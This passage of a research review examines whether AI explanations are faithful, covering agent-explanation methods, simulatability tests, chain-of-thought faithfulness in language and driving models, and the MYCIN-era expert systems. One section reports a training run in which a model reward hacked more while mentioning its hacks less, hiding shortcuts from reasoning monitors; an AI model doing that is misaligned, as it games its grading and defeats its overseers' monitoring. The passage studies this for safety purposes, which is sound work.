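| FAX, reflecting on the draft without testing it | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

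On average, more than two of FAX's five predictions came true, compared with one for the best alternative. Every method that used a language model produced almost equally fluent explanations, so fluency did not indicate which ones were faithful. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports a similar result for models that answer questions about a text. Their answers did not necessarily become easier to predict when a language model rewrote the explanations more fluently.

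FAX's advantage was largest on "why" questions, where it scored 0.54. The other methods that used a language model scored between 0.08 and 0.13, and the raw tool output scored 0.31. This suggests that turning the tools' output into prose without checking it may have made the explanations worse, although there were only ten "why" questions.

The most informative comparison is with the version that reflected without testing. It started from the same drafts and tool results as FAX and considered what to keep, revise or remove, but it could not run the policy. Kim and colleagues scored the unrevised drafts and both kinds of final answer together. FAX scored 0.40 and did better than reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios. The reflected answers scored 0.18, the same as the drafts, so rewriting alone did not help. The same FAX answers had scored 0.46 before, and the drop to 0.40 shows how much the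 score depends on which predictions the evaluator happens to write.

This comparison does not show whether FAX gained because it tested specific claims or because it ran the policy more often. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a version with the same number of extra runs that weren't directed at claims. The final answer may also report a test result, such as "without wood, it moves left", which the evaluator could restate as a prediction. In a separate experiment on tables of data, Kim and colleagues gave less credit for predictions that copied an edit from the explanation, but they describe no such adjustment for Crafter. Some of FAX's predictions may therefore have been correct because the answer was already in the text.

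The tests also depend on the explanation being checked. Kim and colleagues follow the approach of *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), in which people or language models work out what an explanation implies for related inputs. This keeps the tests relevant, but a cautious explanation can get easier tests. FAX may benefit from this because it removes claims that fail and keeps simple ones that it has already tested.

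Kim and colleagues report informativeness partly to guard against this, since an explanation that makes few claims should score poorly on it. But they instruct the evaluator to ignore whether the explanation is correct and to judge how confident a user would feel about predicting what the agent will do. The score is therefore closer to a measure of plausibility than of how much of the policy's behaviour the explanation covers. Testing every explanation on the same set of states would be fairer, as Kim and colleagues suggest.

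The results also depend on the evaluator. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, FAX's score fell to 0.28, compared with 0.17 for the raw tool output. FAX still came first, but by a much smaller margin. Both evaluators belong to the same family as the model that wrote the explanations, so a model from another developer might interpret them differently.

### When general knowledge is enough

An explanation can score high on a simulation test even if it contains nothing specific to the system. Kim and colleagues found this when they applied their methods to three classifiers, which predict diabetes, reoffending by defendants (the COMPAS data) and credit risk. The evaluator had to predict only whether an edit would raise or lower the classifier's estimated probability, so guessing would score about 0.5. A language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74, higher than any other method, including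 FAX at 0.70, even though FAX was given a description of the data and the language model was not.

This is probably because the classifiers had learned what most people would expect, for instance that high blood glucose raises the risk of diabetes. A language model that knows this can describe such a classifier well without examining it. To test this, Kim and colleagues removed each classifier's most important feature (glucose, the number of prior crimes and the loan amount) and retrained the classifier without it. Each cell below gives the score before the removal, then the score after it.

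| Data | Language model without access | FAX |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.79 |
| COMPAS | 0.78 / 0.44 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| Credit | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.66 |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the language model without access. In the main text, its average fell to 0.68 and its COMPAS score to 0.54. The results tables give an average of 0.60, and the detailed table in the appendix gives a COMPAS score of 0.44. The three scores in the appendix table average 0.63, which matches neither published average. In every version, the average fell, mainly because of COMPAS.

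This partly supports the idea that general knowledge had inflated the score. But the score for diabetes rose after glucose was removed, although glucose is the feature most obviously linked to the disease in general knowledge. Perhaps the remaining features still worked as people would expect. Retraining also changes a classifier in other ways, and Kim and colleagues treat the experiment as a diagnostic, not as proof.

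In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, using equal numbers of texts that each classifier had labelled correctly and incorrectly. Always giving the true label would therefore score 0.5. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the language models scored above 0.7 on several data sets. A predictor that matches all of a classifier's correct answers must also match 40 per cent of its mistakes to score 0.7. The language models evidently tended to make some of the same mistakes as the classifiers, even without being given explanations.

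Adding explanations usually made little difference. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the classifier's concept of a dentist with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", yet both scored 0.712 on average. The gains were clearest on a harder task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the language models' prior knowledge was less useful.

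Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" is an obvious remedy, since a predictor then has to learn from the explanation, but Poché and colleagues show that it creates a different problem. A sham explanation that merely revealed which name belonged to which label beat all the real methods. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) had already warned that a predictor may succeed because it can guess from the input alone or because the explanation gives away the answer. Poché and colleagues recommend including a sham explanation as a baseline, testing more of the system's mistakes, using several predictors and choosing unfamiliar tasks. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

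Crafter meets the last of these recommendations fairly well, since the language model without tools scored only 0.14 there. That score is not directly comparable with the model's 0.74 on the classifiers, because in Crafter the evaluator has to name one of 17 actions, and a uniform random guess would be right about 6 per cent of the time. It would also help to know how often the policy repeats its original action after an edit, because a predictor could exploit this without any explanation.

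Even the gain that Mayne and colleagues measure, which allows for what a predictor already knows, need not come from knowledge of the system. Models' own explanations produced a gain of 30 to 36 per cent. Explanations that models from other families wrote for the same answers produced 28 to 33 per cent, which was consistently lower, but only by about 2 to 4 percentage points. An outsider's sensible account of the task can therefore provide most of the measured benefit, at least when the system behaves much as the outsider would.

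### Grading explanations without testing the agent

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg had seven language models explain the actions of agents that balance a pole on a cart or land a spacecraft, using 15 states from each task. The language models received the rules of the environment, the state, the action and scores for how much each input had influenced the action. These scores came from Integrated Gradients, a method related to the gradient maps used on Atari agents.

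Human experts graded each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness and for fidelity. Soundness measures whether the explanation correctly describes the action's effect and connects it to the agent's goal. The researchers use "fidelity" to mean whether the explanation mentions the inputs with the highest influence scores, which is different from a surrogate's fidelity.

On the landing task, GPT-4o scored 1.05 for soundness and 1.02 for fidelity when it wrote a single explanation. Its scores rose to 1.84 and 1.69 when it used a search procedure to repeatedly criticise, rewrite and rate its own explanations. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, improved from 0.48 on both measures to 1.90 and 1.81 after training on explanations by o1-preview, a stronger model. o1-preview itself scored 2.00 on both measures.

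Self-criticism helped here, although reflection did not improve the explanations of Crafter agents. The results probably differ because the two studies measured different things. A language model can find a mistake about which way an engine pushes by rereading the rules in its instructions, but rereading them cannot reveal that a policy ignores iron.

High grades in the Luxembourg study are therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. The fidelity grade measures whether a language model reported the influence scores it was given, and nobody tested those scores by changing the agent's inputs. The soundness grade mainly measures correctness, and an unsound explanation automatically gets 0 for fidelity. If an agent had learned badly and steered away from the landing pad, an explanation that said so would be faithful, but it could score 0 on both measures because it would contradict the agent's supposed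 goal.

Belouadah and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with a majority vote of three language models. The abstract reports an agreement of 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, but the results section gives 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity. The language models identified only one of the 12 explanations that experts had judged partly sound. They tended to give full marks to fluent explanations that were vague or incomplete but contained some correct statements. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem in their main score by checking each prediction against the policy, but their ratings of informativeness could still be affected.

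### Human readers and the cost of checking

Kim and colleagues did not test whether FAX helps people predict an agent's actions. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports such a study for a different method, which fits a decision tree to an agent's behaviour, finds the path through the tree that leads to the action, and has a language model put that path into words. Participants found these explanations as helpful for predicting the agent's next action as ones written by a human expert. But they had trouble recognising invented facts in explanations, so relying on readers to check them would be risky.

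The path through the tree can mislead a predictor. In one test, GPT-4 predicted the next action of simulated rescue workers, with 20 cases for each condition. Without any information about the workers' behaviour, its accuracy was 65 per cent for both of the strategies they followed. Adding the tree path raised accuracy to 95 per cent when the workers were exploring with a long-term goal, but lowered it to 40 per cent when they were following a different strategy with a short-term goal.

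FAX goes back to the policy instead of relying on a surrogate, but this takes a lot of computation. It used about 38,700 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) per question, compared with 14,900 when it stopped after the draft and 6,000 for a language model with unrestricted use of the tools. FAX also needs permission to run the policy and a way to edit the policy's inputs. Without these, it can label a claim as unverified but cannot test it.

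## Agents that state their reasons before acting

The Crafter policies output only actions, so a separate language model has to work out their reasons. Many newer agents are language models, or robot controllers built on one, and they write out their reasoning before they act. This text, often called a chain of thought, comes from the same system that chooses the action, so it may help cause the action. It may also have no influence on it.

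### Through the text or alongside it

A language model generates its output piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it. For an agent that receives an observation o, writes reasoning z and takes an action a, Foutter and colleagues express this as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The last factor contains both z and o, so the agent can compute its action from the reasoning, directly from the observation, or from both. Suppose a driving model receives an image of a fallen tree, writes "lane blocked, change lanes" and changes lanes. The written reasoning may have helped cause the lane change, or the model may have produced the words and the manoeuvre separately from the image.

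To tell these possibilities apart, the tester has to keep the image, change the words to "keep lane" and see whether the manoeuvre changes. Erasing the tree from the image cannot distinguish them, because the words and the manoeuvre could both change in either case.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, try this kind of intervention on language models that answer questions. They alter one step of a model's reasoning, for instance by inserting a wrong sum, and delete everything after it. They then measure the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to the best alternative, and compute

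100 × (original margin − margin after the change) ÷ |original margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. On a set of logic problems, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 84.3, so its answers depended heavily on its reasoning. Gemma 2 9B answered 99 per cent of the problems correctly but averaged −52.5, so damaging its reasoning increased its confidence in the right answer. Gemma's reasoning affected its output but did not support the answer as a reader would assume. Both are small models from 2024. The test deletes text as well as altering it, so a high score may partly reflect the missing text.

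### Deciding whether to speak

*Why2Speak* shows how much this last problem can matter. Its agent, the language model Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation among several people and repeatedly decides whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak if, for example, the group has accepted a wrong deadline. The conversations are synthetic, and speaking is right at only about 13 per cent of the 173,000 decision points. Qwen3-8B can run with or without written reasoning, so the researchers could compare both modes in the same network.

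| Version of the model | Macro F1 | Spoke when it should have been silent | Was silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no reasoning | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original, with reasoning | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained on decisions, no reasoning | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Trained on decisions, with reasoning | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |

Without reasoning, the original model spoke at almost every opportunity. The best version learned to output only its decision about whether to speak, and it performed much worse when the researchers switched its reasoning on. An operator who switched reasoning on to find out why the model speaks would therefore get explanations from a policy that behaves differently.

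To test whether the reasoning influenced the original model's decisions, the researchers cut it off halfway and made the model decide at once. This changed 27.7 per cent of the decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 per cent. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, so much of the effect came from the model reverting towards its behaviour without reasoning. The difference between the two rates, 12.6 percentage points, is therefore a better estimate than either rate alone of what the content of the first half contributes. By this measure, the reasoning had a modest effect.

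### A reward for depending on the reasoning

The researchers then tried to strengthen this effect by training. They compared a reward for correct decisions with one that added a bonus for dependence on the reasoning:

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

"Correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and "dep" is 1 if truncating the reasoning changes the decision. A right decision therefore earns 1.3 if it depends on the later part of the reasoning, and 1 if it does not.

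The bonus did not make the model more faithful. The filler-controlled difference was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 percentage points in three training runs with the bonus, and 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 in three runs without it. Runs with the same reward varied more than the two rewards differed on average, and no run exceeded the original model's 12.6. The researchers point out that the bonus had no filler control, so a model could earn it by depending on having some reasoning present, whatever it said. The formula also gives no bonus when the first part of the reasoning settles the decision, however much the decision depends on that part.

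Agreement with the reference reasons rose from 0.378 for the original model to 0.474 with the bonus, but the reasoning's influence on the decision did not increase. The agreement measure is also noisy. GPT-5 sorted the stated reasons into five types, and when two people independently sorted 120 of them, they agreed on only 38.3 per cent.

### Probes before and after the reasoning

The researchers also trained probes to predict the decision from the model's activations, as others had done for the Sokoban agent's plan. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random "speak" case above a random "silent" case, so guessing scores 0.5. Before the reasoning began, the probe scored 0.664, barely more than the 0.631 of a simple classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for three quarters of the reasoning and rose to 0.976 at the end.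 A probe on the version trained to decide directly scored 0.997 before the model wrote anything.

Before the model writes its reasons, a probe can pick up only what the model has computed from the conversation. A high score suggests that the decision already exists and that any reasons written afterwards may be a rationalisation. A low score is evidence against this but not proof, because the network could store the decision in a form that a linear probe misses. The researchers found a modest early signal on full-length conversations.

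By the end of the reasoning, the activations also carry information about the text the model has just written. If the text ends with "so I should speak", a probe can score well by detecting those words. The score of 0.976 therefore does not show that the reasoning produced the decision, and the filler experiment is better evidence for that.

The same problem affects probes for the reason itself. In 89 cases, the original model stated a different type of reason from the reference. Before the reasoning, a probe for the type matched the stated reason in 25.8 per cent of these cases and the reference in 34.8 per cent. At the end of the reasoning, it matched the stated reason in 40.4 per cent and the reference in 20.2 per cent. The researchers infer that the model constructs its stated reason as it writes, and say that in all the versions they tested, the match with the stated reason largely disappears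 when the probe is applied before the reasoning. Their figures do not support this for the version trained only for accuracy, where the probe matched the stated reason in 51.2 per cent of cases both before and after. That result could be due to chance, as there were only 84 cases and no statistically significant difference at either point.

### Driving models that explain their manoeuvres

A vision-language-action model receives images and instructions and outputs movements. Foutter and colleagues study driving models of this kind. The reasoning in their own model has three parts: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre such as yielding or turning right (z₃). The model then outputs a path for the car. In a mechanistically faithful model, each part depends only on the one before:

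o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

If a tester overwrites one part, the later parts and the path must change accordingly, and the image must have no other route to the action. For the manoeuvre, this means

p(a | do(z₃ = z′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z′)

where "do" marks a value that the tester imposes. Taken literally, the definition is too strict for a real car. "Keep lane" does not specify how the road bends, so the model has to use the image to follow it. A more practical definition would require only that the choice of manoeuvre depend on the words.

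Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions impractical as a training objective, so they derive a condition that they can check without intervening. Five pairs must be consistent:

- the image and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

Under the idealised assumptions, passing all five checks is necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness. Even if a theorem prover verified every step of the stated reasoning, the model might still have computed its path separately from that reasoning.

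To turn the condition into a reward, they trained a critic, Pinocchio, on labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the probability that each pair is consistent. Gemini's labels matched the majority view of human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. The driving model's reward combines the accuracy of its path, the format of its reasoning and the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities. A probability of 0.9 for one pair lowers the reward by about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 lowers it by 2.3, so a single clear contradiction reduces the reward sharply.

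The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes in Germany for agents trained in the United States. Path error is the average distance from an expert driver's path.

| Reward used after initial training | Path error | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reasoning like the expert's, graded by another model | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 | 61.4% |

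Compared with rewarding the path alone, training with Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points and increased the path error by about 4 per cent. But Gemini judged the consistency, and Pinocchio had learned from Gemini's labels, so the comparison favours the model trained with Pinocchio. Another version received a reward based on swapping in reasoning from other cases, which is closer to an intervention, and reached only 43.9 per cent consistency. It may still have come to depend more on its reasoning, since a consistency score does not measure that dependence.

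The researchers also used an image generator to add hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. One model trained only for an accurate path wrote that it should slow down and then sped up, which is clear evidence that its stated reasoning did not control its speed. The model trained with Pinocchio responded to the hazard in its reasoning in 18.2 per cent of scenes and in its path in 31.8 per cent. In 7.6 per cent, it responded in both and its reasoning gave the hazard as the cause of the manoeuvre. The best competing model, Alpamayo-1.5, did so in 4.6 per cent. That is only about five scenes compared with three, though the paper describes it as a 1.6-fold improvement.

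These figures also do not show that the reasoning controlled the path. If the reasoning and the path had responded independently, both would have responded in about 5.8 per cent of scenes (0.182 × 0.318). This is close to the joint score of 7.6 per cent, although the attribution requirement makes that score stricter. Adding a cyclist also changes the image, so it has the same limitation as erasing the tree.

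### Training pressure that made shortcuts harder to see

A reward based on how the reasoning reads, such as Pinocchio's, may improve the text without making the action depend on it. Training that rewards or penalizes the text can also hide what the system does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on one such training run. The model used reward hacks, shortcuts that exploit a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly.

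A penalty on the reasoning text could backfire. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, honest work earns 0.5 on average, and mentioning a shortcut loses 0.6. A shortcut the agent mentions then earns 0.4, less than honest work, but one it doesn't mention still earns the full point. Training therefore favours taking the shortcut and leaving it out of the reasoning.

During Google's run, the frequency of terms related to hacking fell by 61 per cent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall.

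If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent as the associated features, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 but only 80 of the later 126. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would therefore see a modest fall in hacking, even though it had risen by about a quarter.

The figures do not show whether the written reasoning helped produce the hacks. The model may have worked them out without writing about them, or it may have planned them in the text using words that the measurement did not count as a mention. In the second case, the text would still have been part of the cause, but readers would have found it harder to understand. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

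### Explanations that help an observer predict

A model's explanations can be informative when training has not given it a reason to hide something. In the simulation test by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement. The models' reasoning also helped when the predictors read it instead of the explanations written for users.

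The altered questions came from real data, such as records of two patients who differed in at most two ways. This avoids the unrealistic inputs that make many other interventions hard to interpret. The benefit varied by subject, from 6.0 per cent of the possible improvement on moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent on diabetes.

Some failures were unavoidable because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved only 77.8 per cent of the possible improvement. Predictors given the model's explanations achieved 35.6 per cent, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

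These results could hold even if the models did not use their explanations to reach their answers. Mayne and colleagues varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. An explanation written after an answer cannot have caused it, but it can still describe the criteria the model used. Models' own explanations had a slight advantage over those by other models even for the Gemma 3 models, which do no separate reasoning before they respond, though the advantage there was only 1.7 percentage points. This advantage suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider could not infer from the question and answer.

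The finding is compatible with what happened in Google's training run, because the two studies concern different conditions. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they leave open whether the result extends to models that do. Their score is also an average, so it doesn't show the minority of explanations that misled every predictor. Anyone monitoring an agent for shortcuts needs to know about cases where training has rewarded it for omitting something, and an average over medical, business and ethical questions is a poor guide to those cases.

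## MYCIN and the reasons its rules left out

A language model can write reasons that played no part in its action. MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, largely avoided this problem by using the same rules to reason and to explain. It applied hundreds of if-then rules to diagnose infections and recommend drugs. When a physician asked for a reason, it printed an English translation of the rule it was applying. These answers described the program's inferences accurately but left out much of what physicians and students wanted to know.

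The explanation facility began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a command to display the current rule in LISP, the language the program was written in. The team realised that an English version would help physicians too, and Randall Davis later expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW.

### Working backwards from a goal

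MYCIN starts from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and tries the rules that could settle it. If a rule has a condition that MYCIN cannot yet confirm, checking that condition becomes a new goal. Eventually the program needs a fact that only the physician can supply, and asks for it. Each rule's conclusion has a certainty factor, a number up to 1 that indicates how strongly to believe the conclusion if all the rule's conditions definitely hold.

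Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example in which the physician has grown bacteria from a patient's blood. It uses three rules, simplified here:

- Rule 003: if the culture came from a sterile source, and the organism resembles a known member of its category in how it grows with or without oxygen, it is that member (0.9).
- Rule 037: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, its category is Enterobacteriaceae (0.8).
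- Rule 027: under conditions that the example does not list, the organism is facultative (0.8) or anaerobic (0.2).

To identify the organism, MYCIN tries Rule 003, which requires the organism's category. It then tries Rule 037 to find the category. Three of that rule's conditions are already settled, so MYCIN asks about the fourth, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

If the physician types WHY instead of answering, MYCIN prints Rule 037 and separates the conditions it has already established from the one it has not. A second WHY moves up a level, to Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism. The physician can type HOW to move down and see how MYCIN established a condition. For the condition that the organism is facultative, MYCIN cites Rule 027 and both certainty factors. For the condition that the organism is gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number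 of the question the physician answered.

MYCIN finds these answers in a history tree that it builds during the consultation. The tree records each goal, how MYCIN pursued it, which rules succeeded, and why the others failed, so MYCIN can also explain why it did not reach a conclusion. In one example, the physician asks why it ruled out streptococcus. Only Rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and it did not apply because it required a spherical organism and this one was a rod. In another example, MYCIN explains that it skipped Rule 112 because using it would have been circular. MYCIN was trying to identify the organism, and the chain of rules that led to Rule 112 would have required the organism's identity.

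### How faithful the answers were

MYCIN prints the same stored rule that it applies. Its rules use a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English, so nobody had to write a separate explanation for each rule. Editing Rule 037 changes both the program's behaviour and its explanation. Programs in modern logic languages can offer a similar guarantee when they print a derivation.

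The guarantee does not cover everything in the answers. MYCIN lists "facultative" among the established facts, although its certainty is only 0.8. It also prints 0.8 for Rule 037's conclusion, but that figure assumes that every condition is certain, so the program's actual confidence in the conclusion would be lower. A physician would have to type HOW to notice. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, also points out that in rules about causes, the number usually combines how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment. The printed phrase, "strongly suggestive evidence", refers only to the likelihood.

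Explanations of why MYCIN did not try a rule are less reliable than explanations of the rules it used. Explanations of untried rules depend on the interpreter, the part of the program that decided which rules to try and when. The explanation routines could not read the interpreter's code, so programmers wrote their own understanding of it into the routines. If someone changed the interpreter without updating the routines, the explanations could become false.

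One published example also raises a small doubt about the WHY answers. It shows Rule 037 with a further condition, that the organism's category is not yet known, but the WHY answer described above does not list it. The rule may have changed between the two examples, or the display may have omitted a condition the program checked.

WHY and HOW were mostly faithful to the rules and facts that MYCIN used, but the project's members collected examples of poor answers in a seminar in 1979 and 1980. Some answers were poor because a simple question could mean four or five things, depending on what the user already knew and what had been said earlier. Many others were poor because the user wanted to know why a rule was correct, and MYCIN contained no information about that.

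### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975 without medical training, understood every word of this rule but not why it was correct. The medical reason has several steps:

1. Tetracycline settles in growing bones by a process called chelation.
2. This permanently blackens the child's teeth.
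3. Blackened teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
4. The physician should therefore choose another drug.

The rule contains none of the first three steps. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give a similar example, in which a rule for combining carbenicillin with another antibiotic leaves out the fact that the two work better together.

MYCIN only compared the patient's age with a cutoff and excluded the drug, so printing the rule explains that decision faithfully. Adding the story about teeth would make the explanation more useful, but the story would not describe anything the program computed. It may not describe how experts think either. Clancey found that when physicians tried to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often failed or answered slowly and tentatively.

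A justification can be useful even if it is false. Medical students learned the phrase "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid indicates bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited this explanation, but it still helps students remember a rule that works.

Unlike a memory aid, a true justification tells a physician when to break the rule. A child with a dangerous infection may need tetracycline despite the rule against giving it to children, because the infection could kill the child and the drug would only blacken the child's teeth. Someone who knows only the rule cannot weigh these two harms against each other, and MYCIN could not either.

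A justification also has no obvious stopping point. One could explain how chelation works, and then the chemistry of the bonds involved. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation connects to a pattern they already know, such as "this drug causes an undesirable change to the body". He wrote a program that made such connections for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules about bacterial meningitis by relating each one to the usual course of an infection. For the rule about alcoholics, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

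This text explains why the rule makes medical sense, but MYCIN would have reached the same diagnosis without the text. Clancey argues against fixing this by rewriting the rules so that the program reasons through the infection step by step, because physicians often cannot observe the steps. They frequently work out from the diagnosis how an organism entered the body, so a program that needed to know the route first would reason in the wrong order.

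### Strategy hidden in the order of clauses

Clancey discovered a second kind of missing knowledge while developing GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The rule about alcoholics, Rule 535, has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

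If all five hold, the cause may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). The order of the conditions doesn't matter logically, but MYCIN checks them in order and pursues each unknown one as a goal, so the order affects which questions it asks and when.

The rule lists meningitis before bacterial meningitis so that the program works from general diagnoses to specific ones. It lists age before alcoholism so that the program does not ask about a child's drinking. Swapping these last two conditions would leave the rule's meaning unchanged, but the program could then ask that question. The printed rule shows the conditions in the right order, but not that the order is deliberate or what it is for.

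MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. In one consultation, its questions covered neurosurgery, then crowded living conditions, then alcohol, because they came from Rules 511, 533 and 535. The order of entry is the faithful explanation for this sequence. A physician could probably think of a plausible medical reason for it, but that reason would be false. Since MYCIN's explanations do not distinguish deliberate orderings from accidental ones, a student could easily learn the accidental ones as medical practice.

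Clancey recovered the strategy by drawing the tree of goals that the rules generate and listing the order in which MYCIN settles them. The program determines whether there is an infection, then what kind, then whether any cultures are contaminated or show significant growth, then which organism they contain, and then which other bacteria the treatment should cover. Clancey concluded that the explanations lacked three kinds of knowledge: support, which justifies a rule; strategy, which determines the order of work; and structure, the categories that connect the two, such as "common causes" and "unusual causes" of a disease.

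### NEOMYCIN runs its strategy as rules

NEOMYCIN, a reworked version of MYCIN, was an attempt to supply the missing strategy. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes its 30 tasks, such as "test a hypothesis", and its 74 metarules, which are rules about what to do next. None of them mentions medicine. One metarule is that if the program can ask about a characteristic of a recent finding, it should.

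Suppose a patient reports a headache. Headache is the recent finding, and NEOMYCIN's medical knowledge lists severity as a characteristic of headache, so the program prompts the physician for the severity. If the physician types WHY, the program displays an explanation that its current task is to characterise the data just obtained and that severity is a characterising feature of headache. Typing WHY again displays the task that called this one, which is to consider recent findings thoroughly.

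A WHY answer essentially gives the condition that made a metarule apply, and a HOW answer gives the actions that metarules carried out. The program records each task and each successful metarule, so it can also distinguish between different uses of the same task. For example, it asked one patient about fever and later about a history of granulomas (a type of inflamed tissue), both times to test a hypothesis. It explained that it asked the first question because fever is strongly associated with infection, and the second because granulomas make tuberculosis more likely.

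These answers describe the computation, because the metarules select the questions and changing a metarule would change what the program asks. This improves on MYCIN, where the strategy affected the questions but was never stated in a form the program could print.

The wording for physicians is slightly less faithful. Internally, fever "triggers" the hypothesis of infection, meaning that it makes the program consider infection. For a medical user, NEOMYCIN replaces "triggers" with "is strongly associated with". This may well be true as a claim about medicine, but the user no longer learns what fever did in the program.

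Some of NEOMYCIN's strategy also remains implicit in the order of its metarules, as MYCIN's did in the order of its rule clauses, although the problem is smaller. Clancey notes that the order of some metarules makes NEOMYCIN consider alternatives at the same level before more specific ones, but no metarule states this preference. Other metarules are in an arbitrary order. Hasling and colleagues leave explaining the order of the metarules, and justifying the metarules themselves, to future work.

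The researchers found that the program could not properly explain actions hidden inside ordinary functions, so they rewrote two of these functions, for acquiring data and for applying rules, as tasks and metarules. The explanations then matched the program's activity more closely. But one newly explicit reason, that the program was asking a question because it could not work out the answer from its rules, was uninformative for most users.

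### XPLAIN records how it wrote the program

William Swartout addressed the missing justifications while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His test case was a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. An existing version generated explanations by translating its code into English. These could show that the program had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but not why a reduction was sensible. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does.

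XPLAIN's solution is to have one program write another and keep a record of how it did so. The writing program has two sources of knowledge. The domain model contains facts about causes, for instance that low potassium makes parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The domain principles contain general methods, and one of them works as follows:

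1. The goal is to anticipate that a drug will be toxic.
2. The program searches the domain model for any finding that can cause a dangerous effect which too much of the drug can also cause.
3. For each such finding, it writes an instruction to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding and to maintain it otherwise.

For digitalis, the search finds low potassium, high calcium and damage to the heart muscle. The writing program then works out how the advisor should handle a patient with more than one of these. It checks that none of them causes another and that their effects are at least additive. It then arranges the dose reductions in sequence, so that each one scales down the dose left by the one before.

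During a consultation, the finished advisor does only simple arithmetic. If a patient's calcium level is 13 and the threshold is 11, it multiplies the dose by 0.8, lowering it from 0.25 to 0.20. If the physician asks why the advisor asks for the potassium level, XPLAIN uses the record of how the advisor was written to explain that low potassium and excess digitalis both increase the risk of the same dangerous heart rhythm, so the program reduces the dose when potassium is low.

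Suppose someone deletes the causal link for potassium from the domain model after the advisor is finished. The advisor still checks potassium and gives the same dose, because it does not use the link. If the program that wrote the advisor then runs again without the link, it produces an advisor that does not check potassium. A justification that cites the link is therefore faithful to the process that wrote the advisor, but not to what the advisor computes during a consultation.

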